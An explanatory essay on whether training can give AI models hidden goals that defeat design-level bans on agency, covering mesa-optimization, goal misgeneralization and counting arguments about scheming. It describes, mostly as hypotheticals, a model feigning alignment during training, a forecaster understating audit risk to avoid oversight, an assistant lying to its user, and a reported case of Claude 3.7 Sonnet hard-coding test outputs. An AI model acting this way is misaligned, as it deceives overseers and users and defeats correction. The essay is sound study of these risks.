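# Training-induced goals as an objection to design-level bans on AI agency

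## What a ban on AI agency restricts, and where goals could come from

AI agents are systems that pursue goals with little human oversight. They plan, call software tools, keep notes on earlier steps and act on what they find. An agent can do harm before anyone steps in, and some prominent researchers, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), have called for AI that is non-agentic by design. Such a rule might forbid autonomous loops, allow few tools or none, and limit a product to answering questions. One objection is that engineers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour by hand. Training shapes it, and may leave the model with goals that nobody chose. A product could then comply with every rule about its design and still pursue goals of its own.

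A company might sell a forecasting model as a question-answering tool. A health ministry could ask it whether an outbreak will fill the region's hospitals by 1 March and receive a probability. The tool keeps no memory between questions, has no internet access and cannot act beyond answering. Researchers call the actions open to a system in its setting "affordances". These can range from only returning a number, as this tool does, to running code on the internet.

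For the tool to be dangerous anyway, its answers would have to depend on something other than the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 40 per cent, the tool returns 10, and the ministry opens no extra wards. That alone is just a bad forecast. The danger the objection describes requires a pattern of wrong answers that push events in a common direction and go unnoticed among the accurate ones. Similarly, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a dangerous version of their proposed system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The lack of memory makes coordination harder but does not rule it out, since the same model, with the same learned dispositions, produces every answer. People would also have to act on the numbers, because the tool can affect the world only through its readers.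 Honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by a customer are separate problems, which Bengio and colleagues leave outside their safety argument.

### The stages of training

The tool begins as a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, has broad knowledge but continues text rather than answering questions. It is a predictor, meaning a model trained only to estimate what is true or what comes next, not to achieve outcomes.

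Two accounts of the same research programme differ on what a model acquires from pretraining. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, holds that a model of human text is not goal-directed, though further training usually makes it so. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who develop the same design, write that pretraining on human text plausibly leads to the imitation of human drives. In a later essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio explains that people with goals wrote the text, and the patterns a model reproduces carry those goals.

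Fine-tuning turns the base model into something a customer can use. Developers may first train it on worked examples, which for the tool would be questions paired with well-reasoned probabilities. They then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. Raters can prefer a flattering answer to a true one, and Bengio attributes the sycophancy of current systems to this.

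The next stage is outcome-based training, which uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model according to the results of its outputs or actions. For a forecaster, the result is whether the event happened. The reward is commonly based on the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. If the tool assigns probability *p* to an event, it scores (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. If the evidence supports a probability *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest at *p* = *q*, so reporting a probability above or below *q* worsens the score on average. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The derivation assumes *q* is fixed, so it does not cover forecasts that alter the events they describe.

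Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to forecast real events from information available beforehand, and rewarded its forecasts using proper scoring rules once the events resolved. Its Brier score improved by 27 per cent on its pretrained baseline, and its calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) halved. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a forecaster of the same general kind earned $52 in simulated bets on a prediction market's questions, against $39 for a frontier reasoning model. A forecaster trained this way is a borderline case of a predictor, because it is rewarded only for accuracy but trained with the same methods that developers use to train agents.

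Last, developers build the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Scaffolding is code that calls a model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools or permission to act. The forecasting tool has almost no scaffolding. A short program passes each question to the model once and prints the probability.

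A buyer cannot tell from a finished product how it was trained. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster that searched the web and read pages as it worked. They used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, again with a Brier-score reward. Training changed the model's behavior as well as its accuracy, and search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per run. A company could remove the search tool from a model like this and sell the result as an answers-only product. A rule on tools would apply in the same way to that product and to one that had never used the web.

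### Five layers of restriction

Regulators or developers could limit agency at any of five layers.

| Layer | What a rule limits | Effect on the forecasting tool | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions in use | Actions that run without a person's approval | None: it only displays answers | Design-level |
| Scaffolding | Loops, memory, tools | One call per question, nothing stored | Design-level |
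| Model outputs | The form of what the model returns | A probability, with no advice or code | Design-level |
| Training method | Objectives, rewards, feedback | For example, no reward for human approval | Training-level |
| Capability or computing power | Breadth of skill, or size of the training run | A narrower or smaller model | Neither |

A design-level restriction is a rule on what a finished AI product may include or do, so it covers permissions, scaffolding and outputs. The forecasting tool is a good test of the objection because it already satisfies a strict rule on all three.

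Permissions and scaffolding are easy to confuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats that role as something developers can choose regardless of the agent's capability. In the essay's terms, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency, while an agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has low autonomy and a lot of agency. A ban on unapproved actions would restrict the first agent and could leave the second unrestricted, while a ban on tools would do roughly the opposite.

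Rules on scaffolding have another weakness, unrelated to hidden goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with some goal would do next and using other software to carry out the answers. The seller of the forecasting tool controls the program that ships with it, but may not control one that a customer writes around it.

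The same plan would limit Scientist AI's output to probability estimates, with one correct answer to each question given its model of the world. Bengio and colleagues add a filter that withholds an answer when the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too high. However, a rule about outputs need not limit the reasoning behind them. Many current models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and a forecaster could do the same before giving a single probability.

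Training-level restrictions apply earlier, limiting which objectives, rewards or feedback developers may use. Capability limits try to ensure that a system with a bad goal could not do much with it, for instance by confining its knowledge to one domain, but they don't address where goals come from. Restricting computing power is a natural way to limit capability because pretraining needs so much of it, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, has made capable systems cheaper to produce.

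*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* breaks agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and argues that removing any one of them would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The case for acting at any single layer rests on this claim. Design rules mainly remove affordances. A rule about tools does not directly limit goal-directedness, which is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances. The Scientist AI plan limits both affordances and goal-directedness, on the grounds that agency comes in degrees and safety measures need redundancy.

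### Three meanings of "the system has a goal"

A system has a goal in the weakest sense when somebody gives it a task. The forecasting tool has such a goal when the ministry asks it a question, and the task ends with the answer. This doesn't trouble supporters of a design ban, since they can read the task in the prompt.

People also say that a system has a goal when assuming one is the best way to predict what it does. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and MacDermott and colleagues turn it into a numerical measure. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right. If it walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, assuming it wants the cheese predicts its moves better than assuming it moves at random, by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale. If it always walks towards the cheese, the figure is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two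 directions. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. On this measure, the tool could have a goal concerning hospitals only if somebody acts on its forecasts.

The behavioural sense is imprecise. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. Language models show similar ambiguity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The moves alone do not show whether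 the key was a second goal or a distraction. The same paper points out that good behaviour also reveals little about a system's goals, since a system with the wrong internal goal could behave well when doing so served that goal.

The strongest sense requires an internal representation of an aim that the system uses to select its outputs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. A trained model could likewise do its job well without an internal aim, or it could be a "mesa-optimizer", a model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that this kind of search gives rise to coherent objectives,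 but grant that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

Language models can hold modest internal goals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of small programming tasks and looked for a signal of each task before the model began writing it. They found this signal in 122 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They could decode a description of the coming operation about 90 per cent of the time from the line's indentation, three tokens (words or word fragments) before the operation began. When they copied the signal into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same operation there, in different code. This is good evidence of representations that steer output. But the prompt had set every task, and the results suggest that the model kept re-reading the prompt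 to recover them. The results do not show that training had stored a lasting aim in the weights.

The objection needs a goal in this third sense, and that goal must also come from training rather than from the prompt and differ from the task the user set. A given task is not enough, because every tool has one. A behavioural goal would be enough to describe the harm once it had happened, and Bengio frames his own argument that way, writing that systems behave as if they were pursuing what training rewarded. But the forecasting tool is assumed to have passed its accuracy tests, so its record so far supports no goal beyond good forecasting. A critic who expects something else on the questions that matter has to suppose that something inside the model would select different answers there, though the model need not be conscious.

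### The dispute

The parties disagree about whether removing a product's means of acting also removes the danger if training, rather than a designer, determines what the model inside it pursues. Defenders of design limits hold that a model can do little to pursue an aim without tools, memory or permission to act. Critics hold that training can put a harmful aim into a product that meets every design rule. Sceptics of hidden goals think such aims are unlikely, or that "goal" is the wrong description of what training produces. Another group, which includes Bengio and colleagues, would restrict the training itself so that it never rewards a model for the effects of its deployed answers.

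## The objection that training can produce goals nobody designed

The critics' argument that the forecasting tool could be dangerous despite complying with every design rule has five premises:

1. Training selects a model for how well its outputs score, whatever happens inside it.
2. On some tasks, a model that pursues a goal scores better than one that does not.
3. That goal need not be the one the developers intended.
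4. A rule about the finished product leaves the trained parameters unchanged.
5. The goal can do harm through the outputs that the rule still permits.

Premises 1 and 4 are mainly conceptual. Developers adjust a model's parameters according to the score of its outputs. They sometimes also penalise internal features such as large weights, but Hubinger and colleagues describe this kind of selection as very coarse. A design-level restriction, by definition, applies to what comes out of training. It does not change a model already trained, though it could influence later ones, since a company that cannot sell autonomous agents has less reason to train them.

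Premises 2 and 5 are empirical. Pursuing a goal may improve performance on some tasks and not on others, and the harm a model can do through permitted outputs depends on its abilities and on what readers do with those outputs. Premise 3 is partly conceptual, because a finite set of training examples always fits more than one goal, but how often training produces the wrong goal is an empirical question.

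### Search inside a trained model

Training is itself a search for parameters that score well, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its measure of success, which developers write, the base objective. For the forecaster, the base objective is a good Brier score. If training produces a model that runs a search of its own, the model is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and the standard it searches by, which nobody writes, is its mesa-objective.

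The paper expresses the relationship as one maximisation inside another. Let θ be the model's parameters, π a policy (a way of responding to inputs), *B* the base objective and *M* the mesa-objective. Training chooses θ to maximise the average value of *B*(π(θ)), where π(θ) is the policy that maximises *M*(π, θ). *M* affects the training score only through the policy it produces, so two models that have different mesa-objectives but behave identically in training receive the same score.

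Suppose that training rewards a model when a lamp turns on, and that the lamp turns on only when a button is pressed, always ten seconds after the press. A model that aims at light and a model that aims at button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The delay shows that the reward is for the light rather than the press. But the reward depends on what the models do, and since they behave identically, both receive the same reward.

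Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained to play games like chess and Go well might have to learn something like search if programmers don't build it in. The strongest chess and Go programs of the time relied on built-in search. A model doesn't need to search in tic-tac-toe, because it can play perfectly by storing simple rules.

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of the trade-off between stored rules and search. A total training effort *P* is divided among *N* kinds of situation, each needing a different response. All of it can go into stored rules, or *f*(*x*) of it can go into a search procedure that contributes *x* in every situation, with the rest going into rules. The effort that benefits each situation is then (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*. In an invented example, the total effort is 1,000, and the search procedure takes 500 and contributes 20. With 10 kinds of situation,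 stored rules alone provide 100 units each, and search plus fewer rules provides 70. With 100 kinds, the figures are 10 and 25. Search is the better option when there are more than 25 kinds. Hubinger and colleagues admit to "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The assumption that every situation is entirely distinct clearly favours search, since real situations overlap and a rule learned in one often works in another.

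Other features of training could also affect whether a model learns to plan. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can be simpler than a long list of turns. Predicting people may require a model to represent how they plan, and it could use the same machinery to plan for itself. The ability to store intermediate results also makes search easier. Penalising computing time makes planning less likely, as does confining training to narrow tasks, which the paper suggests as a possible remedy.

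A general forecaster has several of these features. It answers questions about epidemics, elections and prices, and most of those questions involve people. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, it also has working memory within each question. A model that only estimated hospital admissions from case counts would have far fewer of these features. They don't depend on whether the finished product has tools or can act alone.

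Even so, a search inside the forecaster could be harmless. The forecaster might compare explanations of the evidence and keep the most probable one. That would make it a mesa-optimizer under the paper's definition without giving it any aim concerning hospitals. The objection holds only if the search is also for the wrong thing.

### How a wrong objective could survive training

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not beyond it. One form is proxy alignment, in which the model's objective is something that correlated with success in training. For example, a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep as many dusty floors as possible will clean well until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another form, approximate alignment, occurs when a network cannot represent the base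 objective exactly and learns a close approximation.

In suboptimality alignment, a model behaves well because of a mistake. The paper gives the example of a robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly represents cleaned-up dirt as destroyed. The robot cleans well because of this error and would stop if the error were corrected. A forecaster with this problem could become less safe as its knowledge improved.

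Proxies can also take less computation to pursue than the real objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but left them caring about food, company and avoiding pain. To see why it should avoid stubbing a toe, a child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. They use the analogy mainly to explain the idea and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

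"Risks from Learned Optimization" discusses several possibilities, the most worrying of which is deceptive alignment, in which a model whose goal differs from its trainers' behaves as they want because doing so serves its own goal. The paper illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible over two rounds of training and three of deployment. If the robot goes to B during training, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, its objective survives and it can reach B three times in deployment.

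The paper gives three conditions for this behaviour:

- The model's objective must extend across parameter updates, so that it matters to the objective what the model does after training has changed it.
- The model must represent the fact that training is selecting it for some base objective, and have some idea what that objective is.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does.

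The forecasting tool would be least likely to meet the condition about lasting objectives. Hubinger and colleagues think training is most likely to encourage these when good performance requires planning across episodes. Forecasting training scores each answer separately, so nothing in that stage requires an objective that lasts beyond one question. Training on long tasks at another stage might produce one.

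The tool could more easily learn that it is being trained. One example in the paper is an agent that forecasts technology stocks and receives data on current AI, from which it could learn about its own situation. To recognize that the threat has ended, the tool might need some sign that a question came from a customer and not from its trainers. Without memory, it would have to find that sign in the question itself, perhaps in a date later than anything in its training data. The sign need not be conclusive, since a model that can't tell the difference might still advance its own objective more by departing from the training objective at random.

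Suppose a forecaster did meet all three conditions, and its objective was to have as many customers as possible rely on it. During training it would report 40 per cent whenever the evidence supported 40, because worse forecasts would lead training to change it. After release it would remain accurate on nearly every question, since customers rely on accurate tools. But a ministry might ask how likely an independent audit was to find serious faults in its forecasting software. The model could report 10 per cent when the evidence supported 40. The ministry might then cancel the audit, and the model's accuracy in training would not have revealed the problem.

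Hubinger and colleagues call their work "still only speculative". They wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They left open whether mesa-optimizers in future systems would be very unlikely, likely and hard to prevent, or likely but preventable. If they are right that most objectives consistent with training are the wrong ones, the danger is more probable, but sceptics dispute this way of counting.

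### Goal misgeneralization

An unintended goal could also appear without any internal search. In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though the feedback in training was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this by behaviour. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits a different task. It need not represent a goal internally. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization as separate routes to unintended goals, and adds that a mesa-optimizer may conceal its objective.

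Goal misgeneralization occurs despite correct feedback, so it differs from rewarding the wrong thing, as when human raters prefer flattery to truth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that both problems can occur in the same system.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. One demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

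The reward had been correct throughout, but the training levels did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Even the original agent responded somewhat to the coin, missing it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

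Another test makes it harder to say what the agent's goal was. One component of the system chose moves and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable, and the character ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The moves fitted the goal "go right", while the reward estimates fitted "reach the wall". This is very different from a single stored aim that selects the agent's actions, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

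Later work with the game suggests that the failure is avoidable. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent using a different algorithm learned the intended goal by continuing to train on levels where the coin had been moved. It received no reward information on those levels, but it did need access to them.

Shah and colleagues found a comparable effect in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt containing ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but it asked unnecessary questions when there were none. For example, when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. Its behaviour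 was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

The Gopher result supports the objection less than it first appears to. The examples in the prompt produced the behaviour without changing the model's parameters, so the experiment does not show that training had stored a goal in those parameters. It does show that a language model can carry over the wrong pattern while keeping its ability to do arithmetic.

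Both experiments are early demonstrations. Gopher is several generations old, and each CoinRun training run took only about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Shah and colleagues also designed many of their examples to show the effect, and acknowledge that these provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice.

Not all of the early cases were artificial. An agent in a simulated 3D world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When researchers replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that this differs from ordinary incompetence because improving a model's understanding of its surroundings may make it better at pursuing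 the wrong goal.

The forecasting tool might be trained on questions that informed commentators usually got right. Estimating the chance of an event and estimating what commentators expected would then give similar numbers and earn similar scores. Training might favour estimating what commentators expected if commentary is easier to extract from text than the underlying odds. Suppose a new disease then appears and commentators are slow to react. The tool could work out from the case counts that there is a 40 per cent chance that hospitals will fill, but it would return 10 per cent because that is what commentators would say.

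The tool might make similar mistakes about other unprecedented events, all in the same direction. Many people would call this a bias, not a goal. It involves no concealment, so the ministry could discover it by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Developers could try the remedy that worked in CoinRun by including questions on which commentators were wrong. But it is hard to know in advance which differences matter because, as Shah and colleagues point out, training always takes place under conditions that later change. A model trained before 2020, for example, had no experience of daily life during the COVID-19 pandemic.

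### What a ban on scaffolding removes and leaves

Shah and colleagues describe two imaginary systems that a ban on scaffolding would affect very differently. The first writes software, and training has given it the goal of getting people to click the button that accepts its code. It uses its internet access to copy itself onto other computers, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written. Without internet access or the ability to run code, the system could not pursue its goal this way.

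The other example is a scheduling assistant that learned, before the pandemic, to arrange restaurant meals instead of whatever its user preferred. When the user asks for a video call to avoid infection, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID. A ban on tools would stop the assistant from making the booking itself, but the lie requires only a conversation, and the user could still believe it and go. A rule limiting outputs to probabilities would prevent this kind of persuasion, though a misleading probability can also persuade people.

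A ban on scaffolding leaves the forecasting tool with no way to store a plan between questions or check whether an earlier answer had the desired effect. These limits are substantial, but the ban does not change the tool's parameters or the computation inside each answer.

A ban on memory in finished products may come too late to prevent search from developing. Hubinger and colleagues think a model that can save and recall information is more likely to become a mesa-optimizer, a model that runs its own search for ways to meet an objective. If developers provide memory during training and remove it before sale, the model keeps whatever it learned while it had memory.

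Similar reasoning applies to Comprehensive AI Services, a model of AI development in which many specialised services do the work often imagined for a single general agent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one of the final services could be a mesa-optimizer. Specialisation might still help, because general search is less useful to a model trained on narrower tasks. This benefit would come from the narrower training, so a rule that only limited a broadly trained model to one task would not provide it.

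### Training for effectiveness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a broader version of the objection. Their book, outlined in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), argues that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the book's online supplement, claims that AIs tend to become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. On this view, developers cannot prevent this by calling a system a tool or wanting it to be docile.

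Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a behavioural sense. *Resources for Chapter 3*, also from the supplement, explains that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it has human-like feelings.

They expect this behaviour because difficult work requires it. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* says an AI could "possibly" cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting through setbacks, making plans or running its own experiments, since a simple drug might be enough, but argues that curing ageing would require a dogged and strategic system. It also uses evolution to explain why a drive need not match the task that produced it. People who pursued hot meals and sharper axes left more descendants without aiming to, and humans later invented birth control.

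The argument is more convincing about persistence than about unchosen goals. A system could work persistently on a task its user set and stop when the task was done. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that pushing on the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing only a limited amount. They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but a claim about the deep structure of planning needs more support than that to cover every useful system. *The Resource Frame* argues instead that training rewards performance on tasks and puts no basic pressure on a system to preserve itself or acquire resources.

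Some of the evidence for this objection comes from products that a design ban would forbid. One cited example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Anthropic observed this in agentic coding environments. It shows that training can produce behaviour that neither users nor developers wanted, but not that the same model would pursue a goal if it could output only a single probability.

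Forecasting is a difficult case for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for another reason. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they accept that good predictors with the same information tend to converge, because there is only one reality to check them against. Systems that steer towards outcomes have no such common standard. A forecaster whose answers people can check therefore has little room to favour a goal without becoming less accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares would still not treat it as a pure predictor. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* argues that reinforcement learning adds steering to a model's outputs, and that even training for pure prediction would probably do so eventually. But when the reward is a Brier score on events the forecast cannot affect, it directly favours steering only towards accurate answers.

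### Insufficient or futile

If the five premises hold, design limits are insufficient, because a product can comply with them and still be dangerous. It does not follow that the limits are futile, meaning that they make almost no difference to the danger. That conclusion needs a further premise:

6. The outputs that the rule permits are enough for the system to do about as much harm as it could do without the rule.

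Suppose, for illustration, that training has a 10 per cent chance of giving a model a harmful goal. A model with such a goal has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it has tools and autonomy, but a 5 per cent chance if it can only answer questions. Limiting models to answering questions then reduces the overall risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The limit would be futile only if a model with a harmful goal still had close to a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster when it could only answer questions.

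An account of how goals arise cannot establish this sixth premise. If a system were far more persuasive than any person and governments acted on whatever it told them, it might do nearly as much harm through answers as through tools. A forecaster that gives single probabilities to a ministry with its own epidemiologists has much less opportunity to do harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give a practical reason to expect design limits to fail. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they argue that passivity conflicts with usefulness, and that AI companies have already retrained seemingly lazy systems to push harder. If customers want AI that takes initiative, companies will have a strong incentive to weaken or evade a ban. This is a reason to doubt that a ban would last, and it could make one futile in practice even if the sixth premise were false. But it does not show that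 a compliant product would be as dangerous as the same model with tools. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in theory serve only as an extension of its user's will, though they think building one would be delicate and difficult.

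## The view that hidden goals are unlikely or are the wrong description

Some sceptics accept that a model could have a hidden goal but see little reason to expect training to produce one. Others doubt that a trained model has a single goal to hide. They think it has a collection of habits, or that any goals belong to the characters it plays. If either group is right, the forecasting tool poses different risks, but a model without a hidden goal can still give harmful answers, and a ban on tools and autonomy does not stop it from answering.

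### The counting argument

In his report *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined whether advanced AIs will do well in training in order to gain power later. He calls this "scheming", a power-seeking form of deceptive alignment.

The argument is that doing well in training may be a good way to gain power, whatever the power is for. If so, a very wide variety of goals would give a model a reason to do well, while the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. For example, a forecaster that aimed at accuracy would score well, but so would one that aimed at more customers, more computers or more paperclips, provided it understood that training would change it if it scored poorly.

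In the strict version of the argument, schemers outnumber other high-scoring models, so training will probably select a schemer, other things being equal. Carlsmith describes this version but relies on a looser one, which he admits is "not especially principled". He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility of scheming deserves real weight unless something about training rules it out.

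Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent under particular conditions. The model must pursue goals coherently, understand its own situation and be somewhat more capable than a human. It must also have gone through pretraining and then human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. He has several reservations:

- Scheming may not pay. Training might go on changing the model's goals however well it performs, or the model might never get enough power to make the effort worthwhile.
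- A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal and watch for chances to defect. This extra reasoning could lower its score.
- Before a model understands that it is in training, any goal that costs it reward counts against it.
- Counting goals can understate how strongly training selects among them.

A forecaster trained only on single questions would not meet Carlsmith's conditions, and he suggests that shorter training tasks could reduce the risk. An agent trained on month-long projects might meet them, even if its tools were removed and it was sold as a forecaster. A design-level ban would apply equally to both products.

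### Why the same argument would predict memorisation

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same form of argument leads to a conclusion known to be false. Consider a network learning to add two numbers, each between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The network in the experiment they cite was trained on 992 problems, leaving 99,999,008 pairs for which it could return any of these sums. That means 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 functions fit the training data, and almost all of them fail at addition. If training picked one at random, the network would have essentially no chance of learning to add. In practice, networks do learn to apply their training to new problems.

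Networks that fail in this way do exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately searched for networks that fitted their training data but did badly on new examples. The networks they found scored below 53 per cent on those examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that scored 98.5 per cent. Training is evidently much more likely to reach some solutions than others that fit the data equally well, which a simple count of solutions does not take into account.

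Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing favours one over another. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle and a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord, and the share of goals that are dangerous likewise depends on how one lists the goals.

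A selection process can also make a rare outcome common. In the discussion below the post, its author observes that few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not hard to create conditions in which legs evolve. He still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence gets weaker the more the count differs from how developers train AI.

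### Counting algorithms instead

Evan Hubinger, the first author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", objected in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that they had counted functions, meaning complete lists of inputs and outputs. He would instead count the algorithms that could produce the behaviour, giving simpler ones more weight.

Another commenter shows why this matters with the example of a network that can store one megabyte, or 8 million bits. Memorising the training data takes half of that and leaves 4 million bits that can take any value, so 2^4,000,000 networks memorise the data. A simple general rule takes one kilobyte and leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 networks follow the rule. By this count, networks should usually learn the rule. The memorisation example therefore refutes the argument that counts functions, but not Hubinger's version.

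A later comment on the essay argues that scheming could be simple. A program that aims at helpfulness has to specify helpfulness, while a program that aims at whatever happens to be in some corner of its memory can be shorter, and almost anything it found there would make it a schemer. But deception takes more computation than honesty, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any gain in simplicity, partly because both schemers and non-schemers need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values.

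Belrose and Pope's defenders replied that results about idealised programs may not carry over to neural networks, which learn through many small adjustments. They asked for a count based on mathematical models of real networks, but the exchange did not produce one. Hubinger welcomed that kind of count but said it was very hard to connect low-level properties of networks to something like deception.

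The two sides also disagree about what the success of ordinary training shows. Carlsmith responded that a schemer need not overfit, since it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. Other commenters argued over the CoinRun agent, which mostly learned to pursue the coin once a small share of training levels placed the coin randomly, even though countless strange goals also fitted those levels. This result is good evidence against the idea that training almost never produces the intended goal, but poor evidence about deception, because the agents were far too simple to scheme.

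The strict counting argument fails, and the corrected one has not yielded a probability. Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They offer some positive reasons, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But they give these reasons only briefly, and the failure of one argument is not enough to justify such a low estimate. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a companion critique, makes the more modest claim that it removes a common reason to expect scheming without proving scheming impossible.

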